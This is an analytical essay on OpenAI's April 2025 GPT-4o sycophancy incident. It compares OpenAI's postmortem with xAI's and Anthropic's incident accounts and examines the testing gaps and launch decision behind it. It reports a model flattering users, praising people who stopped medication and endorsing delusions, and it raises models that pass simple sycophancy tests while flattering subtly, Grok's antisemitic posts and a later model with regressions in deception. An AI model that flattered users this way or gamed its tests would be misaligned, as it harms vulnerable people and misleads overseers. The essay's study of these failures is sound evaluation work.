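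OpenAI's planned corrections vary in how specific they are. Lunney and colleagues want each action item to have a concrete outcome, a narrow scope and a clear end point. By that standard, the plan to add sycophancy evaluations to the launch process is reasonably good, although OpenAI set no passing score. The promise to explain known limitations when announcing an update is better, because anyone can check the next announcement. Other items are much vaguer. OpenAI planned an "alpha" phase, in which volunteers try a model before launch, only "in some cases". It said it would value hands-on testing more, which has no end point. It also promised to "improve" its offline evaluations and A/B tests, and Google singles out "Improve" as an example of wording too vague to measure. A promise that met the standard might be to withhold any update that scored worse on sycophancy than the model it would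 replace by more than a stated margin.

OpenAI avoided the common mistake of guarding only against the failure that had just occurred. Lunney and colleagues warn against adding a monitor for that exact failure, since the next one will probably differ. OpenAI's commitment covered behavior problems in general, not just sycophancy, and the company also said it would test adherence to the Model Spec more widely.

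OpenAI's postmortem doesn't list an owner, priority or completion date for any of the corrections. This is less damaging than it looks, because Google's guidance was written for internal documents, and OpenAI may have kept a fuller internal version. Publishing staff assignments would also do little for users, but without completion dates, outsiders can't tell whether a promise is overdue.

Lunney and colleagues recommend steps to detect the next incident sooner and to reduce the number of people it reaches, but OpenAI's postmortem includes almost none of either kind. Nearly all of its corrections concern the period before launch. OpenAI did not propose releasing updates more gradually, even though the April rollout took two days, and it did not set a level of complaints that would trigger a rollback.

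OpenAI's two posts also include no steps to repair the damage already done. After a software outage, this might mean restoring lost data. Here it would mean helping people whom the model had encouraged to stop their medication or trust a delusion. They would not learn from the rollback that the earlier advice came from a faulty version. In a later set of proposals on sycophancy, Georgetown Law (2025) recommended that companies directly notify users who were exposed to harmful sycophantic answers.

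### What xAI and Anthropic published

Google's standard is demanding, and AI companies were only beginning to write public accounts of this type in 2025, so other developers' accounts from that year may be a fairer comparison. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had to explain two failures of its chatbot Grok, and Anthropic a period when its Claude models gave worse answers than usual.

Grok's first failure came on May 14, when it began posting about "white genocide" in South Africa. xAI blamed an unauthorized change to the system prompt and said, in a statement reproduced by IT-Online, that the change had "violated xAI's internal policies and core values". The company promised to publish Grok's prompts, prevent employees from changing them without review, and set up a team to monitor answers around the clock, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized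 modification'*. It did not disclose who had made the change or how, as *xAI blames unnamed unauthorized employee for chatbot introducing white genocide into conversations* noted. Outsiders could still verify the publication of the prompts, but they could verify few of OpenAI's corrections.

In July, Grok praised Hitler and posted antisemitic replies. xAI's explanation, which Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quoted at length, was far more precise this time. The company gave the approximate hour of the faulty update, said it had been live for 16 hours, and published three instructions it blamed, including one telling Grok not to fear offending "people who are politically correct". It found them through ablations, which are tests that remove one element at a time. OpenAI reported no such tests, but they are much quicker to run on a prompt than on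 reward signals, which require retraining the model to test.

xAI attributed the July failure to "deprecated code", meaning old code that should no longer have been in use. It did not explain why its testing had let the change through. In the *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (2025), US lawmakers asked which of the checks promised in May the company had put in place, and whether its evaluations before release had shown any warning signs. OpenAI had answered the second of these questions about its own update without a letter from anyone, which is probably the best single point in its favor.

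Anthropic's account came after weeks of complaints. On September 9, the company reported two bugs in its public incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), and on September 12 it promised a technical postmortem. The postmortem, McAllister's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025), followed on September 17 and described a third bug. The most widespread bug sent requests to the wrong servers, affecting about 0.8% of requests to the model Claude Sonnet 4 at first and 16% in the worst hour. Around 30% of people using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message misrouted.

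| | OpenAI, May 2025 | xAI, July 2025 | Anthropic, September 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| How long the fault lasted | About five days, including the rollback | 16 hours | About a month for the longest-running bug |
| Figures on impact | None | Duration only | Share of requests and users affected |
| Cause | Several training changes, with unknown shares | Three lines in the instructions | Three bugs, traced to settings and code |
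| Why the checks missed it | No sycophancy test, and uneasy testers overruled | No explanation | Evaluations not sensitive enough |
| Main corrections | Behavior problems can block a launch | Old code removed and new prompt published | Better evaluations, also run on live systems |

Anthropic's figures are the clearest advantage any of these documents has over OpenAI's. Misrouted requests are easier to count than flattering replies because server records show where each request went, and the percentages measure exposure to a bug rather than bad answers. OpenAI could still have published the equivalent figure, the number of people who used GPT-4o while the update was live, without judging which replies were sycophantic. Estimating how often the model flattered people would have meant reading or automatically classifying private conversations. Anthropic had a similar difficulty, and said in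 the passage Willison (2025) quoted that its privacy controls had kept engineers from examining the interactions they needed.

Anthropic's corrections also did not satisfy everyone. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) reported commenter Mike Hearn's complaint that Anthropic seemed to lack unit tests (small automated checks on individual pieces of code) and had mostly promised to rely more on evaluations. It also quoted an OpenAI employee praising the write-up. Willison was "really glad" about the write-up, much as he had been about OpenAI's. Engineers tend to appreciate a detailed account of a failure, whoever publishes it, so their praise is stronger evidence of a useful document than of a well-run publisher.

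Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published in April 2026, went much further than OpenAI's postmortem. It traced a decline in quality to three changes and gave the dates on which the company had made and fixed each one. For one change, it quoted the exact instruction at fault, which limited the length of Claude's replies. Weeks of internal testing had found no problem with the instruction, but broader tests after users complained showed a 3% drop on one evaluation. Anthropic called another change, its decision to have the model think less by default, "the wrong tradeoff". The company promised more gradual rollouts, and it reset usage limits for all subscribers, a form of redress that OpenAI's postmortem lacked.

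Compared with what others published in 2025, OpenAI's postmortem includes little measurement but is unusually frank about a human decision to overrule a warning. It is hard to compare the companies on frankness, because xAI and Anthropic may have had no overruled warning to disclose.

### From disclosure to responsibility

The postmortem's candor is evidence of a candid company only insofar as a less candid one would have acted differently in the same position. OpenAI could hardly have stayed silent, because by the time it published its first post, screenshots had spread widely, Altman had already conceded the problem on X, and Willison (2025) had heard from several journalists who wanted to write about it.

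A calculation with invented numbers shows why this matters. Suppose there are two kinds of company. A candid one explains its failures as a matter of principle, while a reactive one does so when keeping quiet would cost more. Before OpenAI publishes anything, an observer thinks each kind equally likely. After a failure this public, suppose that a candid company would publish an explanation with probability 0.9 and a reactive one with probability 0.6. By Bayes' rule, the probability that OpenAI is candid, given that it published, is

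0.5 × 0.9 / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 0.60.

The observer has moved only from 50% to 60%. Now suppose that nobody outside had noticed the failure. Even a candid company might not publish every such case, so let its probability be 0.5, and let the reactive company's be 0.05. The result is

0.5 × 0.5 / (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.05) ≈ 0.91.

A candid company publishes less often when there have been no public complaints, but doing so is much stronger evidence of candor, because a reactive company would almost never publish then. The xAI and Anthropic accounts described above also all followed public complaints, so none of them provides this stronger evidence.

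Defenders of OpenAI can reasonably reply that publicity forced the company to make a statement but not to give this much detail. OpenAI's first post supports them, since it shows what a minimal statement looked like. Nobody outside the company knew about the testers' unease, so revealing it looks more voluntary than forced. Suppose that, among companies that publish, a candid one would include such a warning with probability 0.5 and a reactive one with probability 0.1. An observer who was 60% confident that OpenAI was candid should then become about 88% confident.

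The size of that increase depends on how risky it would have been to keep the warning secret. Several people at OpenAI knew about it, and weeks earlier someone testing the company's models had complained to the press about shortened safety checks. A reactive company that expected a leak might prefer to disclose the warning first. If that raises its probability of disclosure from 0.1 to 0.3, the observer's estimate ends at about 71%, still well above 60%. The disclosure is therefore some evidence of responsible handling even on a fairly cynical view of OpenAI.

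The order of the two posts complicates this, because OpenAI left the testers' concerns out of the first one even though the people who approved the launch already knew about them. It may have wanted to establish the facts before saying more, which would be sensible. It may also have hoped the short post would be enough and changed its mind when readers wanted more detail. Responding to criticism has some value, but it is closer to what the reactive company in the example would do. The calculation also assumes that OpenAI's disclosures were accurate, and later reporting contradicts parts of them.

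Candor about one incident is only part of responsible handling. Lunney and colleagues write that a team that leaves its action items unfinished is "implicitly agreeing that it is acceptable to suffer the exact same outage again". In an example from Google, a fault in the company's maintenance software erased the disks of a whole class of its machines around the world within minutes. A similar failure three years later did far less damage because engineers had carried out the corrections from the first postmortem. People who read that postmortem when it was new could not have known that the corrections would be made.

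## The case that the disclosure exposed weak pre-release checks

The case against OpenAI concerns which faults its checks could find before the April 25 release and how it weighed its testers' unease against good scores.

### What each check could detect

For some models, OpenAI's safety evaluations also include frontier-risk tests, which are tests of whether a model could cause severe harm, and red teaming, in which people try to make a model misbehave. Only some checks were launch-blocking, meaning that a bad result could stop a release by itself.

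| Check | What it could detect | What it showed for this update | Could it block the launch? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Changes in mathematics, coding, chat performance, personality and general usefulness | Results "generally looked good"; no scores published | OpenAI did not describe them as blocking |
| Vibe checks | Anything an experienced tester notices in conversation | Some testers felt the behavior was slightly off | No |
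| Safety evaluations | Mostly direct harm by malicious users, plus bad answers on subjects such as suicide and health | No results published; the update presumably passed | Yes |
| Frontier-risk tests | Ability to help with cyberattacks, biological weapons and similar dangers | OpenAI did not say whether it ran them | Presumably, for models that get them |
| Red teaming | Known harms and possible new risks | OpenAI did not say whether it ran any | Presumably, for models that get it |
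| Small A/B tests | Average ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns | Users seemed to like the update | No stated rule; the good result decided the launch |

OpenAI runs its safety evaluations before its A/B tests, so the update, which reached A/B testing, presumably passed them. These evaluations covered health, which made them the checks most relevant to the worst answers of April, those about stopping medication. OpenAI did not explain why they missed the problem. One possible reason is that, in the tests it described, someone asks the model a question, whereas the people in the reported exchanges announced something they had already done. A model might answer "Should I stop taking my medication?" with care and still congratulate someone who says they have stopped.

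Red teaming was the only check that OpenAI described as a way to uncover new risks. The company reserved it for frontier models and risky new kinds of product, and a small update to an existing model probably counted as neither. The test message about radio signals in the walls, which @AISafetyMemes wrote and posted that week, was in effect amateur red teaming. It exposed the fault in one exchange, although it is unclear how many other messages the account tried first.

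OpenAI's offline evaluations covered personality, but the company admitted afterward that they had not been "broad or deep enough" to catch sycophancy. Lambert thought OpenAI had made its training more complex faster than it had expanded its tests. He also pointed out that memory makes ChatGPT behave differently for each person. To test that properly, OpenAI would have to invent users who cover the whole range of normal use, which he considered almost impossible.

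### The decision to launch

OpenAI said it had to decide whether to withhold an update with good results "based only on the subjective flags of the expert testers". It launched the update because trial users had liked the model, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

The phrase "only the subjective flags" makes the testers' warning sound minor. The testers knew the Model Spec well, and OpenAI relied on them to catch problems that automated tests and A/B tests might miss. The vibe checks were therefore meant for cases like this one, where the testers and the metrics disagreed.

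It is less clear what the testers warned about. OpenAI wrote that sycophancy "wasn't explicitly flagged" in hands-on testing, because some testers were more concerned about the change in tone and style. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, takes this to mean that OpenAI had told testers to focus on tone and style without mentioning sycophancy, which would put the fault in OpenAI's instructions. The sentence could also mean that the testers themselves cared more about tone, which would suggest that they did not recognize the problem either. On both readings, the people who approved the launch knew that testers were vaguely uneasy, but as far as OpenAI has said, nobody had warned them that the model would praise people for abandoning treatment.

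Lambert was sympathetic for this reason. He wrote that models that feel odd are common, and that testers can find it very hard to say what is wrong with one, or even to be sure that anything is. Many programmers, for example, still thought Anthropic's Claude 3.7 was worse than the version before it because it invented facts and behaved strangely. AI researchers are also used to making progress by raising measured scores. With hundreds of signals available, most of them good, holding back the update on a feeling would have seemed risky. Lambert still considered the launch a mistake. He wrote that OpenAI "got too deep in the data" and quoted Jeff Bezos's remark that when data and anecdotes disagree, "the anecdotes are usually right", usually because the company is measuring the wrong thing.

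Bezos's point can be put in numbers, all of them invented here. Suppose that one update in ten is badly sycophantic, and that testers feel uneasy about 60% of the sycophantic updates and 20% of the others. Once they feel uneasy, the probability that the update is sycophantic rises from 10% to

0.1 × 0.6 / (0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.2) = 25%.

Good scores in mathematics and coding do nothing to lower that figure if a sycophantic model is as likely to get them as any other. It stays at 25% whether there are ten such scores or several hundred. A good A/B result can even raise it. If users like 80% of sycophantic updates and 60% of the others, the probability becomes

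0.25 × 0.8 / (0.25 × 0.8 + 0.75 × 0.6) ≈ 31%.

The result that led OpenAI to launch might then have been a reason for slightly more suspicion, if users like flattery and someone in the review was considering that possibility. Experiments by Cheng and colleagues support the first condition, and OpenAI's staff had at least been discussing the risk.

The same numbers also support Lambert. At 31%, more than two thirds of the updates that worry testers and please users would be fine, so a company that canceled all of them would throw away a lot of good work. Mowshowitz's proposal was less drastic. He compared the testers' unease to Chesterton's fence, which G. K. Chesterton said not to remove until you know why someone put it there. Mowshowitz argued that OpenAI should have had to find out why the model felt wrong before it could decide to launch. If the testers objected collectively, he thought,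 those who wanted to release the update should have had to convince them.

OpenAI described a choice between launching the update and withholding it, and did not mention a short delay to investigate. This seems to me the most serious criticism of the decision, because a delay would have done so little harm. The company expected the update to be fairly subtle and had not announced it in advance, so a delay would not have missed a public release date.

 

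A company that can reverse a bad release within days may serve its users better by moving fast, because useful improvements arrive late if every update waits for more checks. That works well for irritating praise, which stops when the company withdraws the model, but badly for someone who has already stopped taking medication. OpenAI has also since accepted a far larger setback than a few days' delay. *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety* (Pearl, 2026) reports that the company canceled a whole model in September 2026 after finding regressions in deception and in asking for permission.

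### A rule without a test

Critics agreed most about the missing sycophancy test. Adler, who once led OpenAI's testing for dangerous capabilities, wrote in *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now?* (sjadler, 2025) that the company "definitely should have had tests for sycophancy". Georgetown Law cited both the Model Spec's instruction and OpenAI's public promise of "rigorous measurement", and concluded that the company had released the update prematurely. Mowshowitz saw a wider pattern of OpenAI testing for particular faults but never for worrying behavior in general. He wanted a test for everything in the Model Spec that a model might plausibly get wrong.

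OpenAI had existing sycophancy tests to work from. In 2022, Ethan Perez and colleagues at Anthropic published evaluations in which an invented user describes their background and views, then asks a question with a fixed set of answers. The test counts how often the model picks the answer that matches the user's view. Georgetown Law linked to these evaluations and to a second public set, from the 2023 study by Sharma and colleagues, as measures that anyone could use.

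A tester can ask each two-answer question twice, once as a user who favors the first answer and once as a user who favors the second. The score is the share of responses that match the user's opinion. A model that ignores the user's opinion gives the same answer both times and scores 50%, while one that always agrees scores 100%. If the old version of GPT-4o had scored, hypothetically, 60% and the new one 75%, reviewers could have weighed that increase against the A/B result. Without such a test, the testers could cite only their unease, which also made them easier to overrule.

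It is unclear whether the 2022 evaluations would have caught the April 25 update, because they measure agreement with opinions on multiple-choice questions, while the update's worst answers were open-ended praise and encouragement. The second set is closer to that behavior because it includes requests for feedback on writing that the user says they like. But the experiments by Williams and colleagues give reason to doubt standard tests in general, and Adler asked what such tests would have shown if OpenAI had run them. He had also told Goldman that a company trying to train sycophancy out of a model might instead teach it "don't be sycophantic when it'll be obvious". Such a model could pass a simple test and still flatter people in subtler ways.

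A better test would have used conversations like the ones people have with ChatGPT. Its prompts could have included the Model Spec's example of the McDonald's haiku. The subjects matter too. Anthropic found sycophantic behavior in 38% of Claude conversations about spirituality and 25% of those about relationships, according to figures Willison quoted in May 2026, and described these two subjects as exceptions. A test made up mostly of factual questions could miss both.

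Testing has limits. In *Evaluation blind spots and eliciting moving targets*, a post on a Columbia University statistics blog, Jessica (2025) compared the work to whack-a-mole. Each new kind of feedback in training can disturb behavior that seemed settled, so the developer has to re-examine the whole model, and the standards shift as people find new uses for it. Jessica also doubted that experts' judgments of a model's personality are stable or very informative about an update's risk.

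Later evidence partly supports that doubt. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that clinicians who rated the model's replies in conversations about mental health, suicide and emotional reliance agreed with one another only 71–77% of the time. If clinicians disagree that often about specific replies, model designers will surely disagree about whether a personality feels right. This is a good reason not to expect any set of tests to be complete, but it does little to excuse OpenAI for having no test for a fault it had already named and described in public.

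### Malicious users and vulnerable ones

OpenAI's blocking tests mostly checked whether the model refused users who might want help with a crime or a weapon. In the April episode, the user was the person at risk. Refusal tests are a poor measure of how a model responds to a sincere person with a bad idea, because a model can become more agreeable without becoming more willing to help build a weapon.

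Jessica thought it naive to separate a model's behavior and personality from other safety risks, given how much the public had already discussed chatbots persuading people of false things. Jessica also found it "weird" that OpenAI still treated these risks as less pressing than cyberattacks or biological weapons. Perhaps the company preferred to think of its models as brilliant strategists and paid too little attention to people who used them for emotional support. This is speculation, but it fits OpenAI's admission that personal advice had not been a primary focus.

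Jessica also gave OpenAI's best defense, which is that the problem is easier to see in hindsight. It is easier to foresee what might happen if a model explains how to make a poison than if it becomes slightly warmer. Giving priority to weapons is also defensible because a successful biological attack could kill huge numbers of people and could not be undone. But OpenAI could have kept its tests for catastrophic risks and still allowed a serious behavior problem to stop a launch, as it promised to do in the postmortem.

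### Why a small trial misses rare harm

OpenAI said its A/B tests "didn't have the right signals" to show sycophancy in enough detail. Better signals would not have fully fixed the tests, because a small trial includes very few of the people a sycophantic model is most likely to hurt.

In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that around 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania in a given week. OpenAI did not say how many people had tried the April 25 update before launch, but if 10,000 had, about 7 of them would belong to this group. Among the 500 million weekly users OpenAI reported in April, the same share would be about 350,000 people.

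Now suppose that 80% of people are satisfied with the old version, and that the update turns all 7 of the vulnerable people in the trial from satisfied to dissatisfied. Average satisfaction falls by 0.07 percentage points. If OpenAI compares two groups of 10,000, the standard error of the difference, a measure of how much it varies by chance, is

√(2 × 0.8 × 0.2 / 10,000) ≈ 0.57 percentage points,

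or about eight times the fall that OpenAI would be looking for. For a fall of 0.07 points to equal two standard errors, each group would need about 2.6 million people. Even if the vulnerable group were ten times larger, the fall would be only slightly bigger than one standard error in the smaller trial.

In the example, everyone the model harms is dissatisfied, which makes the A/B test look better at detecting harm than it is. Someone whose delusion the model has endorsed may well be delighted and click the thumbs-up.

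The 0.07% figure counts people whose messages contain possible signs of illness, which is different from measuring harm caused by the model. Many of these people would have been ill without ChatGPT, and the figure includes conversations in which the model answered well. It comes from six months after the update, when ChatGPT ran on a different default model. OpenAI warned that the estimate might change materially, and that when a condition is this rare, even an accurate detection system may flag more healthy people than ill ones. Georgetown Law criticized the company for not explaining its method in detail. According to Tangermann's *Former OpenAI Insider Says It's Failed Its Users*, Adler complained that the company had given no rates from earlier months for comparison. Without those rates, outsiders cannot tell whether the share rose in April. The estimate is still good enough for the calculation,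 which needs only a rough idea of how many vulnerable people use ChatGPT.

Developers can find rare problems more efficiently by writing test conversations that resemble them. In its October post, OpenAI gave this as its reason for not relying on usage data alone, and described an evaluation of more than 1,000 difficult mental health conversations. An automated grader judged that an earlier version of GPT-5 behaved as OpenAI wanted in 27% of them, and that the updated version did so in 92%. OpenAI had picked conversations that models were likely to fail on, so the percentages are a poor guide to ordinary use. But they show that about a thousand well-chosen conversations can reveal a large difference between models without exposing users to the worse one. OpenAI was already running offline evaluations in April, but they did not include the right conversations.

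Rarity explains only part of what the A/B test missed. The milder flattery was common enough for ordinary users to notice within a weekend, so some people in the test must have seen it too. The test probably recorded it as user approval.

OpenAI responded to criticism of its testing by saying that no set of evaluations will catch everything, and that with subtle changes in tone or style, "real-world use helps us spot problems". An account from Connor Leahy, who runs the AI company Conjecture, gives this some support. He said that when the update arrived, he began receiving at least ten times as many "universal theories of intelligence and consciousness" by email as usual. He called this purely anecdotal, but this kind of effect appears only when a great many people use a model at once.

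OpenAI could have tested the update in real use by releasing it to 1% of its users first. That would have been about 5 million people, enough by the calculation above to detect even a very small fall in satisfaction. It would have exposed about 3,500 people with possible signs of psychosis or mania to the update, instead of 350,000. A staged release would still have needed better measures than thumbs ratings, but complaints would have reached OpenAI while 99% of its users still had the old version.

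### A slip or a grave failure

John Pressman, who writes about language models, thought outsiders could not judge how serious the failure had been. The postmortem gave "simply not enough detail" to show whether OpenAI had made a small deployment error or faced a major emergency. The company might have taken every reasonable precaution, which he considered the bad news, or its staff might have been "idiots". He thought this uncertainty was a bigger problem than the flattery. Even so, he thought it significant that OpenAI had no internal test for something in its own Model Spec.

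Mowshowitz answered that Pressman was right about the training but too cautious about the launch. OpenAI had skipped a fairly easy test for one of the most likely faults, then overruled the experts who noticed something wrong, so he called the process close to a "five alarm fire". Like Pressman, he thought carelessness was the more hopeful explanation, because careless mistakes are much easier for a company to fix than a problem that persists despite careful work.

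Mowshowitz is more convincing about the missing test, because OpenAI admitted the omission and it counts as a failure without further detail. Pressman's caution applies more to the overruled warning. OpenAI did not say how many testers were uneasy, how strongly they objected, or how much users in the trial had preferred the new version. It also did not say how testers had felt about the five earlier major updates to GPT-4o. Overruling them in April was an understandable habit if they had been uneasy about most of those updates and nothing had gone wrong, but if they had never objected before, OpenAI ignored their first warning.

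## Whether OpenAI's account was accurate and complete

For almost seven months, most of what the public knew about the decision to launch came from OpenAI. Then *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), published in the *New York Times*, gave a second account based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. Some spoke with OpenAI's approval, and others spoke anonymously because they feared losing their jobs.

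The two accounts agree on the main events. Testers thought something was wrong with the update, but OpenAI released it because users in a trial liked it. Both accounts also agree that the launch process included no sycophancy test, although the *Times* added that staff were already working on one. The accounts differ on what the testers had noticed, what the trial had measured and how good the restored model was.

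### The sources behind each point

The 40 people were sources for an investigation that goes back to 2020, and far fewer of them vouched for any one detail of the launch. Employees called the April 25 update "HH" and the preceding late March version "GG".

| What the *Times* reported | Sources given | What OpenAI had written |
|---|---|---|
| Trial users preferred the update and were more likely to return daily | Four employees | Trial users "liked it" |
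| The Model Behavior team said the update felt off | One member of the team | Some testers felt it was "slightly off" |
| The team created a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy | Three employees | Sycophancy "wasn't explicitly flagged" in hands-on testing |
| The restored March version was sycophantic too | No number given | Its responses were "more balanced" |
| OpenAI kept the March version for its gains in math, science and coding | No number given | Nothing |
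| Training gave too much weight to exchanges that users liked | No number given | Several changes combined, with user feedback "likely amplifying" the effect |

The reporters don't say whether the groups of three and four overlap, so there could be anywhere from four to seven people. A small number of sources matters little where OpenAI has confirmed the point. For example, only one person told the *Times* that the team thought the update felt off, but OpenAI had already admitted this in May. The reason for keeping the March version is harder to assess, because the reporters didn't say how many sources gave it and OpenAI has not publicly confirmed it.

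### What the testers had noticed

Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, ran the vibe check. According to the *Times*, the team found that the updated model did too much to keep conversations going and validated users in over-the-top language. The team then created a Slack channel to discuss the problem.

If that happened before the launch, the testers had identified the fault and not just felt uneasy. This would remove much of the basis for Lambert's sympathy for the decision, which was that testers find it hard to say what is wrong with a model. It would also make OpenAI's phrase "only the subjective flags" look misleading.

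OpenAI's sentence could still be literally true. "Explicitly flagged" may refer to a formal test report, and a team can discuss a problem on Slack for days without putting it in the document that decision-makers read. The Slack channel may also have been one of the internal discussions of sycophancy that OpenAI mentioned in the postmortem. Hill and Valentino-DeVries mention the channel before they describe the decision, but they don't give its date or say whether anyone who approved the launch had seen it.

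Hindsight could have affected some of these recollections more than others. Someone who felt vaguely uneasy in April could easily remember, by November, having spotted sycophancy. Three people are less likely to have imagined a Slack channel, so it is fairly safe to accept that the channel existed, but its timing and original purpose are less certain. OpenAI could settle both by publishing the channel's creation date and a few messages from before April 24.

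The charge that OpenAI made a false statement remains unproven. There is a stronger case that its account was incomplete, because readers of the postmortem had no way to know that the team had discussed sycophancy by name.

### What the trial measured

OpenAI wrote that it had launched the update because of "positive signals from the users who tried out the model". The four employees said one of those signals was a rise in how many people came back each day.

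According to the *Times*, the rate at which people returned to ChatGPT daily or weekly had become an important measure at OpenAI by April 2025. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, oversaw the update. He told the reporters that the company had hired an audience measurement firm in early 2023, and that this was "controversial at the time" because some colleagues did not see why usage mattered.

OpenAI's failure to mention return visits is more an omission than a contradiction, since they are among the "usage patterns" that it said its A/B tests measure. Lambert assumed in May that the tests covered engagement time. But OpenAI did not say which patterns had improved, and its statement that users "liked it" suggests satisfaction, whereas return visits also help the business. If OpenAI had mentioned them, readers would have asked whether it launched the update partly for growth.

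People can visit a chatbot more often because it has become more useful or because they enjoy its flattery. Cheng and colleagues later found that people intended to return more after sycophantic replies. OpenAI also had reason for caution from a study it had worked on with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in the autumn of 2024, which surveyed more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and followed 981 people for a month. On average, the people who used ChatGPT the most had the worst mental and social outcomes. Lonely people may use it more, so the study does not show that heavy use harms anyone, but it does make extra use a poor sign of benefit.

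OpenAI's spokesperson, Hannah Wong, defended the measure, telling the *Times* that return visits are a sign that people find ChatGPT useful. This is reasonable for many updates, but not for one whose main fault is being too pleasant.

Lambert heard from people who train model behavior at AI companies that user retention "isn't remotely on their radar", which seems to conflict with the *Times* account. Both can be right, because the product team could have favored retention when choosing between finished models. OpenAI's engineers made many candidate versions, narrowed them to a handful with the best scores for intelligence and safety, and compared those in A/B tests. Suppose two candidates are equally useful, but one flatters more and so brings 51% of its users back the next day instead of 50%. A team that chooses the model with the higher return rate will choose the more flattering one,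 even if nobody trained either candidate to keep people talking.

The reporters concluded that "performance metrics won out over vibes". They did not report that return visits alone decided the matter, and the trial users had also preferred the update's answers. Still, if the four employees are right, OpenAI left out a commercially sensitive part of the result.

### The version OpenAI restored

Reports differ on which version of GPT-4o OpenAI restored. The *Times* said it was the one from late March, while *The User Is Always… a Genius!* named gpt-4o-2024-11-20, from the previous November.

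The evidence favors a return to the March version of GPT-4o over the November one. OpenAI said in the April 29 entry of its *Model Release Notes* that it had reverted "the most recent update to GPT-4o", and the update listed before that one is dated March 27. Returning to the November version would also have undone a January update that extended the model's training data from November 2023 to June 2024. The confusion may come from how OpenAI names models for developers. It had offered them the March version as chatgpt-4o-latest and had only promised one with a date in its name, so the November version may have been the newest dated one.

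The March version also had a flattery problem. Altman implied this on the Sunday before the rollback began, when he blamed "the last couple of GPT-4o updates", since the only other recent update in the release notes is the one from March. In the same post, which Willison reproduced, Altman added that there were "some very good parts of it". This is consistent with the reported reason for not rolling back further.

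Press reports also suggest that the sycophancy predated the April 25 update. Al-Sibai, in *Sam Altman Admits That New OpenAI Updates Made ChatGPT's Personality Insufferable*, wrote that Altman's post followed "weeks of user complaints", although the April 25 update was only two days old when he posted. eWeek's *ChatGPT's Flattery Problem* traced complaints about unnecessary praise to the March 27 update. In 2026, The Decoder's *OpenAI kills the AI model users loved too much* concluded that after the rollback "the previous version remained sycophantic".

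OpenAI called the restored version "more balanced" in both of its posts. It probably was more balanced than the version it replaced, since complaints surged after April 25. OpenAI also wrote in the first post that it was "actively testing new fixes", which suggests it did not consider the rollback a complete fix. But OpenAI did not tell users in either post that the restored version was also sycophantic, though less so. Anyone who read only the official explanations would have thought the sycophancy began on April 25 and ended by April 29.

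How much this matters depends on how long people used each version. OpenAI's release notes list only one other change to GPT-4o before GPT-5 replaced it as the default in August, a May 12 adjustment to its image-creation instructions. If the notes are complete, the March version stayed in place for about 100 days after the rollback, compared with about five days for the April 25 update. With equal use per day, the withdrawn update would have had to produce harmful flattery 20 times as often to match the March version's total. Nobody outside OpenAI knows the real ratio, but even if the March version's flattery was much milder in each conversation, it could easily have reached more people.

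The *Times* found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine were hospitalized and three died. The reporters did not match these cases to versions of the model, and the cases alone cannot show that ChatGPT caused the crises. But they described ChatGPT as a "yes-man echo chamber" for some people throughout the spring and summer, a period mostly after the rollback.

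OpenAI may have had good reasons to keep the March version, since an older one would have been worse at coding and science and might also have flattered people. *Inside OpenAI's Decision to Kill the AI Model That People Loved*, a *Wall Street Journal* article carried by To Vima, reports that by early 2026 officials were saying internally that they had found GPT-4o's potential for harm difficult to contain. This doesn't establish what they knew in May 2025, but Altman's post shows that the company's chief executive already considered more than one update too flattering. OpenAI left this out of both explanations.

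### What OpenAI knew before April

OpenAI began its account with the April 25 update, but there were earlier warning signs. In February, according to eWeek, members of the model behavior team told The Verge that they wanted to eliminate "empty praise" and make ChatGPT less of a "people pleaser". In March, Altman and other leaders received a wave of puzzling emails from people who said that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had and was revealing mysteries of the universe. Altman asked some of his lieutenants to look into it, and Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told the *Times* that the emails "got it on our radar".

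Hindsight is less of a concern here, because Kwon spoke under his own name and the February interview predates the update. OpenAI's statement that it had discussed sycophancy risks "for a while" is accurate but vague. It does not indicate that users had been writing to the chief executive about strange conversations a month before the launch.

OpenAI also wrote that "even a year ago" it had not seen people use ChatGPT as much for deeply personal advice. That may well be true of how common such use was, but the danger was not new to the company. In 2020 its staff debated whether to let the companion app Replika, whose users often fell in love with their chatbots, use OpenAI's technology. Gretchen Krueger, then a policy researcher there, tested how the technology answered questions about eating disorders and suicidal thoughts, and found that it sometimes gave disturbing, detailed guidance.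 Krueger told the *Times* that some of the harm to users had been foreseen.

### What staff said in the first days

On Monday, April 28, McLaughlin said that OpenAI had launched with a system message that had unintended effects. This does not match the postmortem, which mentions the system prompt only as part of the remedy. The accounts differ mostly because McLaughlin was writing before the company had finished its analysis. Willison's later correction also ruled out the main suspected cause, the instruction to match the user's "vibe".

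OpenAI's account leaves a small gap because the company ruled out only one phrase, not the whole message. In *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, Mowshowitz noted that OpenAI had not said whether it changed the system prompt in the update. Any such change was probably minor, since OpenAI still had to replace the model after rewriting the prompt.

Georgetown Law quoted Jang as saying in a public question session on Reddit that OpenAI "didn't bake in enough nuance" when it used feedback from users. This matches the first post, in which OpenAI blamed short-term feedback. The *Times* also reported that on that Monday, OpenAI teams examined how they had made the update and decided that they had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked. By Friday, however, OpenAI was blaming several changes in combination and presenting the ratings as one example.

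It seems more likely that OpenAI's first diagnosis was too simple than that OpenAI later diluted an embarrassing finding. The longer explanation was also more specific about how OpenAI had used the ratings. The reporters may have described the early diagnosis as though it were the final one.

### Allowing for haste

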